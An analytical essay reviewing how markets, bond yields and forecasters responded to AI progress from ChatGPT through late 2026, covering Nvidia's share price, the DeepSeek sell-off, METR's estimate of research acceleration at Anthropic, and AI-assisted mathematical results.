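| Date | Nvidia's closing price | Change since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | $169 | |
| December 30, 2022 | $146 | −14% |
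| May 24, 2023, before the revenue forecast | $305 | +80% |
| May 25, 2023, after it | $380 | +124% |

In the first month after ChatGPT's release, investors showed no sign of expecting it to raise Nvidia's profits much. Nvidia's shares climbed from January 2023 onwards. On May 24, Nvidia (2023) forecast revenue of $11.00 billion for the quarter then under way. Analysts had expected $7.17 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia data center revenue, outlook strong due to AI infrastructure boom*. The shares rose more than 23% that evening, according to CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*.

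The forecast came 175 days after ChatGPT's release, so the recognition lag was just under six months. That is the longest reasonable estimate, because about three-quarters of the rise (on a logarithmic scale) had already happened by then. Some of the early rise may have been a recovery, since the shares had roughly halved in the year before ChatGPT. The wider market explains very little of it, as the S&P 500 gained only about 1% between November 30 and May 24.

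Analysts were slower than traders. Almost six months after ChatGPT's release, they expected Nvidia's revenue for the next quarter to be $7.17 billion, slightly less than the $7.19 billion it had just reported for the previous one. Even their upward revisions were too small. Morningstar's *Nvidia Stock at a Glance* now forecast that yearly data-center revenue would double from $15 billion by fiscal 2025, but it reached about $115 billion.

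### DeepSeek and the January 2025 sell-off

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, on December 26, 2024. The company said in its technical report that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, very little by the standards of American laboratories. It released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that point.

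The lag was 32 days from V3 and seven from R1. US exchanges were closed on the day R1 came out, but investors had four trading days to react that week, and Nvidia's shares ended the week higher than they started it. Very little technical news came out over the following weekend, but DeepSeek drew more attention as its app climbed to the top of Apple's US download chart.

The simplest explanation for the fall is that investors expected developers to need fewer chips. The heavy fall in electricity producers' shares is consistent with this. But the $5.6 million excluded research, earlier experiments and the price of the chips themselves, so it was a poor guide to what a rival would have to spend. Cheaper AI can also increase total spending. If the cost of a task falls by 90%, developers need less hardware only if usage grows less than tenfold.

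Investors may instead have worried about competition. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, which could reduce what American developers could charge, and therefore what they could afford to pay Nvidia. Or the shares may already have been expensive, and DeepSeek prompted investors to sell. Nvidia regained more than two-fifths of the loss the next day, which suggests that some sellers had overreacted, though it doesn't show which worry was overblown.

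None of these explanations involves slower progress in AI. R1 was a sign of fast progress, so anyone who used Nvidia's share price to measure AI ability would have mistaken it for a setback.

### Why transformative AI might raise interest rates

Interest rates can be used to infer what investors expect from AI without guessing which company will profit. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if people expected AI to cause human extinction or to raise world economic growth to at least 30% a year. People would have less reason to save if they expected to be dead soon or far richer, so borrowers would have to offer lenders higher rates.

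The standard equation is

*r = ρ + σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *ρ* is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. *σ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *σ* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

If *σ* is 1 and *ρ* is 1%, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct by next year, someone who lends $10 and wants to get $10 back on average has to ask for $20, which is an interest rate of 100%.

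Investors are not certain about any of this, so in the January 2023 essay that first set out the argument, Chow and colleagues calculated how various probabilities would affect the 30-year real rate.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 points |
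| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

With Cotra's dates, the model gives an interest rate of 5.8% if extinction is impossible and 6.3% if it is certain to follow, so whether the AI turns out well makes little difference to the rate. Without transformative AI, the model gives 2.8%. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and rates in the countries they studied had never gone above 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a fortune.

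The historical evidence linking real interest rates to growth is decent. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. But the data cover only 20 to 40 years, the periods overlap, and growth never came near 30%.

Rates are also noisy. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. This rise was almost twice the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The method can rule out a widespread, confident belief in very short timelines but could easily miss a moderate one.

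If investors were sure of seven years of 2% growth followed by three of 30%, the equation would put the average real interest rate at 11.4%. The 10-year US Treasury yield was well below that on November 5, 2026, at 4.84% before subtracting inflation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*), which still rules out such confidence. Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

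### Why the bet is hard to make

A trader who is sure that transformative AI is close has little reason to bet on interest rates, because the bet has to pay off while money is still useful. Nobody could collect after human extinction, and winnings would matter much less to people whose incomes were growing by 30% a year. Rates would therefore have to rise well beforehand, which requires many other people to reach the same conclusion and save less. A few thousand convinced investors can't noticeably reduce the world's savings, however much they spend. On this view, interest rates reflect what ordinary savers expect more than what the best-informed traders know.

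Chow and colleagues reply that traders can sell as soon as others catch on. They argue that refusing the bet makes sense only for someone who expects AI to take over almost overnight and also doubts that markets absorb information quickly. That seems too strong, because a trader who bets early can lose a lot of money. Their example is a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds that loses about 20% of its value for each point that rates rise. Betting against it would earn about 60% if rates rose by three points. But if rates first fell by a point, the trader would lose about 20% and might have to put up more cash or close the position. Someone who is right about AI but ten years early could run out of money before the bet pays off. AI shares are a more attractive bet for most such investors, since they can pay off with each step of progress.

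The equation may also be incomplete, because it treats everyone as sharing in the growth. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, Maresca (2026) models an economy in which people differ, and finds that the safe interest rate can fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages may expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept lower interest on safe bonds. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this argument about inequality, but argued that rich investors have more influence on prices and would want to save less.

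Uncertainty about growth also lowers interest rates, because people save more as a precaution. In the simplest version of the model, with *σ* at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth lowers the rate by two points. This is much smaller than the effect of 30% growth, but large enough to offset the rise in rates from a modest chance of such growth.

### Bond yields around model releases

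*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond prices respond to AI news. The July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, it tracks the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds from several weeks before the release to several weeks after.

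Bond yields fell around AI model releases. For some bonds, the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks. A drop of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%, which is a lot for such a huge market. Yields typically began falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some models.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the same number of dates in each year. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the yields backwards or forwards in time. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around the same time. The table shows how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme, after a correction for testing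 many bonds.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 98% | 74% |

The result for all 30 releases is suggestive at best, because correcting for the choice of the better of two windows doubles the 3.9% to about 8%. The result for releases that coincided with earlier Metaculus dates is much stronger, and it kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases or controlled for economic news. It could still be a coincidence of timing, because there are only 17 such releases and the windows overlap heavily in 2025.

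They ran the same analysis on Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500. Apart from brief periods early in the window, neither moved differently from what one would expect around random dates. Nvidia's share price, the price people most often cite as a sign of AI progress, therefore showed no consistent response to new models, while government bonds apparently did.

But bonds moved the opposite way from what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. To explain this in a simple model where everyone shares the same fortunes, each AI release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 points of yearly growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. It is hard to believe that investors stopped expecting most future economic growth during three years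 in which AI models improved.

Maresca's model offers one possible explanation. Another is that AI makes rich households richer, and they save much of the gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should fall around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of that.

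None of these theories explains why yields fell around good news but did not rise around bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Around those 13 releases, Metaculus forecasters pushed back their predicted date for general AI, under one demanding definition, but on average they slightly raised their probability of human-level AI by 2040.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of private models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download, such as DeepSeek's. If this holds up, investors may care about who will own the profits from AI as well as how capable it becomes. Faster AI progress could therefore push interest rates either up or down, so forecasters can't infer a late arrival date for advanced AI from low rates without first knowing which effect is larger.

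### The share falls of late 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, hit a record on October 6, 2026. On November 5 it fell 5.5%, to 11.9% below that record. Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD fell 17.3%. Stanciuc notes that this left Nvidia's shares down 2.6% for the year, barely five weeks after the company had reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion. The shares were down even though AI had improved enormously during 2026.

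Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gives political and financial reasons for the fall. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that opposition to data centers would slow construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses could threaten about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller data-center companies to borrow, and the cost of insuring one such company's debt, CoreWeave's, reached a record. Investors also doubted that the enormous spending on AI would earn an adequate return.

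On the same day, METR published evidence that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. Technology shares had already sold off the day before, and the reported reasons are enough to explain the fall, so the timing is not evidence that METR's assessment caused it or that investors had read the assessment and disagreed with it. The Treasury yield also fell that day, from 4.90% to 4.84%. This matches the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found around good AI news, but yields also usually fall when frightened investors move from shares to bonds.

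Share prices kept falling. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, lost more than 4% on November 25. On December 4 Nvidia fell nearly 8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Nvidia's fall followed newspaper reports that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets and that Nvidia might file a quarterly report late. Missed revenue targets are a good reason to pay less for AI shares, but a company can miss them while its models improve faster than ever.

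## Faster model progress and solved open problems, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model well above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic tracks its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To see whether progress had sped up, the company divided the trend's slope after a chosen date by its slope before that date. The ratios in the model's system card (a developer's public account of how it tested a model) ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date chosen.

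The range is so wide because one strong model can greatly change the slope of a short trend line. Suppose a company has been gaining 15 points a year and then releases a model 5 points above its trend. A line that starts a year before the release climbs 20 points in that year, or 1.3 times the old slope. A line that starts three months before the release climbs 8.75 points in a quarter, or 35 a year, which is 2.3 times the old slope. Neither line shows whether the company will keep up the new rate or go back to 15 points a year. So nobody could tell from the April figures whether there had been a one-time jump or a change in slope. Anthropic credited human research for the improvement and gave no details.

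### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied in much more detail whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equal to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, headcounts and staff surveys.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. The redactions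 are a bigger problem than the free model use or the job offer, because the published case now depends mostly on AECI.

The table compares progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate. The figures for all developers come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and the rest come from EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

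| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A speed-up of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The 95% interval assumes METR chose the right method, so the range in the second row is a better guide to the uncertainty. Hardly anyone would notice a speed-up of 1.1.

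The unreleased models are important to the result because they continue along the steeper line. From the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), refitted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they match a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, the same combination of jump and faster growth that reasoning models brought in 2024. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, so they are probably versions of the same models and add little independent evidence.

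The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make those models a poor comparison.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The faster improvement that Epoch AI found in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's did not start improving faster until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the best models would now be improving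 four times as fast as they did originally, and they are not.

This explanation fits the figure of 1.4 and the fact that in June 2026 the best reasoning models were still close to the trend line that began with o1-preview. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. But METR has a different explanation for why progress has stayed fast. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it says it has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

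In company revenue, a change in who leads can look like a general acceleration. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

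### What a doubling implies

If AI is responsible for most of a twofold speed-up, it must be speeding up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if methods normally account for between half and two-thirds of progress. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If labor and experiments matter equally and only labor increases, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share,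 Cotra uses a range of two to three times faster improvement in methods, which requires four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so the final estimate is about ten times as much labor.

Informal polls of Anthropic's employees produced estimates of up to 12 times. METR gave these little weight because the employees had not thought about the question for long. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the square root. If labor mattered twice as much as experiments, the range of four to nine would shrink to about three to five.

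Cotra argues more broadly that better models could speed up the research that produces the next ones. A straightforward extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data from one company is weak support for such a large extrapolation, especially since other reasonable methods give speed-ups anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration extends to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by models' ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own research. At 80% success, the implied length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap doesn't rule out an acceleration, because performance on messy work could lag behind benchmarks and still speed up. But Naam also finds that the lengths OpenAI measured grew much more slowly from June to October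 than the extrapolations implied. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader work is uncertain.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. The loss reflects how well each model predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code before any reinforcement learning. In a paper for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model typically gives to the right token had been growing by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

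The 2020 scaling laws suggest the opposite. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by the same percentage every year, so each year's drop in points should be smaller than the last.

The bend in METR's chart may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. A model code-named Spud came out around March 2026, close to the bend, and OpenAI's president described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas to a backlog of computing power in five or six months, so the steep line should flatten once both run out. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The argument is plausible, and if it is right, the bend is a delayed jump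 instead of a lasting change of slope, but testing it will require data from later models.

Reinforcement learning can't directly explain the bend, because it comes after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss doesn't reflect this later training. Loss is therefore a clean measure of pretraining but an incomplete measure of ability, since a model learns much of its skill at science and programming in the later stage. The paper also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve.

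The ECI shows no comparable bend. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a benchmark score may come after thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a large improvement in loss need not produce an equally large improvement in benchmark scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

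Nobody outside the two companies could have detected either break promptly from these data. METR published its estimate for Anthropic about 13 months after the October 2025 break, although Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview had given a public hint of it after about six months. METR published its analysis of OpenAI's loss about nine months after the February 2026 break.

### Who expected research to speed up

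In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about almost exactly this kind of acceleration (METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025). Participants estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both extra computing power and better methods, and its growth is measured by how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match a new model.

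The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The question is still open, and a twofold speed-up for one year at one company would not settle it. But the baseline in METR's assessment of Anthropic starts in 2024, after the period in the pilot's question. From about then, the best ECI scores were already rising nearly twice as fast as before, so a further speed-up by a factor of 1.4 would bring the pace to about 2.6 times the original rate. ECI points aren't effective compute, so this comparison is rough, but it makes the superforecasters' 8% look low.

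Participants also said how various test results would change their forecasts. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18% and the experts' would barely change, at 20.5%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not only if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. By METR's account, Anthropic's research sped up before AI came close to replacing researchers, so a forecaster waiting for that sign would have missed the speedup. Most of the gain must have come from people working with AI, because AI systems were not yet making major contributions to model training on their own.

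Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had studied the question closely, expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, guessed that AI would roughly double the pace of companies' research once models had time horizons of about six months. On the current trend, that would happen in early 2028. If METR is right about Anthropic, that date was more than a year too late.

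Even Anthropic's public statements were somewhat low. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was worded with less certainty, and that METR used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. That is just below the factor of two at which Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's published estimates kept rising that autumn. Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 in one system card and about 1.7 in another, before METR's 1.9.

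### The AI Futures Project changes direction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. That December the project released a new forecasting model, and its members moved their predicted dates later. Eli Lifland's median for full automation of coding went from 2030 to early 2032, although the 2030 forecast was for a slightly more demanding milestone. The project had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when it wrote the scenario. METR later dated a speedup in Anthropic's progress to two months before the December release.

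The project then reversed course in 2026. The table shows median dates for two milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher* is harder to build, because it must be more valuable than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
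|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

METR's revised time horizons explain part of the April change. The AI Futures Project also cites Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his threshold for an automated coder from completing three-year tasks with 80% success to completing one-year tasks at the same rate. Sales were also some evidence, as Anthropic's coding tool was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

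The project also compared events with its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which pointed to a takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July the estimate was about 75%. These figures suggested that the forecast was too fast but had the right general shape.

METR's report changed this picture within a week. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it adds 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, so progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In *AI 2027*, progress reaches that level five months later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the acceleration "very unexpected". Even Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They all now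 expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

The direction of the change is reasonable, but its size is questionable. The forecast relies on a guess about how much of a speed-up is due to AI, and the best evidence for that speed-up is secret. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3. In that case AI would be adding only 0.24, and the scenario's schedule would look much less cautious. The project has moved its dates later once and earlier at least twice in less than a year, so its next revision could easily go in the opposite direction.

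Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring panel had barely changed their answers by mid-2026. In the spring round, they were asked when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone covers far more than AI research, so someone could accept METR's findings and still expect law or medicine to take decades. The round also closed in May, before METR had begun its assessment. But the panel answered after the release of Mythos Preview, which had already led other forecasters to ask whether progress was accelerating.

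### METR's count of discoveries

Benchmarks and loss are indirect evidence of what AI can contribute to research. METR also looked at discoveries themselves. Its *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 14, 2026) collects records from many fields and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

| Record | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
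|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by June 24 |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
| Security flaws reported in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by August 4 |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems | just under two a year | three, one of them partial |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 Elo points a year | no sign of acceleration |
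| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2.3713 since 2024 | no change |
| Millennium Prize Problems solved | one since 2000 | none |

(cURL and OpenSSL are widely used pieces of internet software.)

The growth in reported security flaws is the clearest change, though it partly reflects how much money companies now spend looking for them. Reported flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to be using grew by only 10%. Attackers may need time to catch up, but many of the new finds were also minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating.

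METR concluded that mathematics had accelerated "somewhat". The number of papers is a poor measure, because AI makes it easier to write papers as well as to discover things. Green's list is better, since a mathematician chose the problems in advance. At the old rate, we would expect about one solution by mid-August, and the chance of three or more is roughly 12%. This is suggestive, but anyone who checks many lists will find a few like this by luck.

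Individual results were more impressive than the counts. Anthropic's Claude Fable and the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that Stephen Smale proposed in 1998 for the next century. An OpenAI model constructed a "non-sofic" group, which settled half of another problem on Green's list. METR also quotes Anthropic's account of how Claude reached a result related to the Riemann hypothesis after an employee who was not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. METR still counted the hypothesis as unsolved.

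By contrast, METR saw no clear acceleration in any of seven optimization problems, including chess programs, data compression and the matrix multiplication exponent. This puzzled METR's researchers, because a January 2026 paper had reported new records on all five optimization problems its authors tried, at very little cost. METR's researchers suggested that some problems might be harder for language models than others, that companies might have spent more on some fields, or that AI laboratories might be keeping discoveries to themselves.

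### Three famous problems in three months

The counts for Millennium problems and the exponent were both out of date by the end of November.

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions. On September 8, 25 days after METR published its counts, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that they do not always, because the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with the help of AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed.

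Extrapolation would have given these results almost no chance. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution in any three months is about 1%, and the chance of two is about one in 20,000. METR had sensibly called this record too sparse to use. The calculation also treats solutions as independent, but a model good enough to solve one famous problem is much more likely to solve another.

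Better evidence existed, but some of it was private. gw guesses that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. If so, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss was a warning that outsiders did not see until more than two months after the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge also had unpublished work under way on the same problem. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it, and OpenAI denies having seen the work. Either way, a forecaster who knew about both efforts would have put the odds far above 1%.

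The public evidence could also lead people to expect too much. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that mathematicians would have "at least a million proven conjectures and solved open problems" by the end of the year, and that about 99% of current questions would be answered. METR called this an extreme view. Four of the seven Millennium problems, including P versus NP, were still open in late November.

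### How far ahead of the trend was 9/4?

The matrix multiplication result can be compared with an actual trend. Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications with the usual school method. Faster methods need about *n* to the power ω, and mathematicians have been lowering the best known value of ω since 1969. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 it released the second half of the result, a proof that no method can do better, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

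The best value was 2.8074 in 1969, 2.3755 in 1990, 2.3737 in 2010 and 2.3713 in 2024. The new result lowers it by 0.1213, to 2.25. From 2010 to 2024 the value fell by 0.0024, or about 0.00017 a year, and at that rate the new drop would take about 720 years. But from 1969 to 2024 it fell by 0.4361, or 0.0079 a year, and at that rate the new drop would take only about 15 years.

| Period used for the earlier rate | Yearly fall | Years of progress in the new result |
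|---|---|---|
| 1969–1990 | 0.0206 | 6 |
| 1969–2024 | 0.0079 | 15 |
| 2010–2024 | 0.00017 | 720 |
| 1990–2024 | 0.00012 | 990 |

AI Impacts' formula also subtracts the two years that had passed since the last record. That makes the jump about four years at the 1969–1990 rate, too small to count as "substantial", and 13 years at the 1969–2024 rate, which is enough. At the rate for either of the later periods, the jump is several times the size needed to count as "large".

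The later periods are a fairer test of what a forecaster could have expected in August 2026. Progress had nearly stopped for 34 years, and a rate that includes the 1970s and 1980s assumes it would resume. Go programs had also plateaued before AlphaGo, though for only three years. In both cases, extending the plateau was a reasonable way to forecast another year of the same methods but a poor way to forecast the effect of a new method.

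Many experts thought that the true exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, so they expected a large improvement to be possible even though decades of work had failed to find one. In this respect, their beliefs were more useful than the trend, but those beliefs didn't help predict when the improvement would come. The exponent is now known to be exactly 9/4, so the experts were wrong about the final value, and the record that METR was tracking can't fall any further.

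## Lag times, misses and false alarms compared

The table compares the main forecasts from all the cases. "Late" means the predicted date was after the event, and "early" means it was before. Trends marked "reconstructed" were calculated afterwards. An empty cell means either that nobody made a relevant forecast or that there is no later forecast from which to measure the lag.

| Event | Method | Forecast beforehand | Date error, or probability given to the outcome | Recognition lag |
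|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet wins ImageNet, 2012 | Researcher surveys | | | nearly 4 years |
| AlexNet wins ImageNet, 2012 | Trend (reconstructed) | 23–24% errors | 3–6 years late | |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | Individual experts | 2015 to 2024 | 1 year early to 8 years late | |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | Trend (reconstructed) | 2015, 2020, 2023 or never | 1 year early to 7 years late, or more | |
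| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | Metaculus | win over any professional; win over Lee | 30%; 64% | at most 5 months |
| 50% on MATH, 2022 | Hypermind contest | 2025 | 3 years late | |
| 50% on MATH, 2022 | Metaculus | | | under 3 weeks |
| ChatGPT achieves five surveyed tasks, 2022 | Researcher survey | 4–10 years away | 4–10 years late | 13 months |
| ChatGPT achieves five surveyed tasks, 2022 | Nvidia's share price | | | under 6 months |
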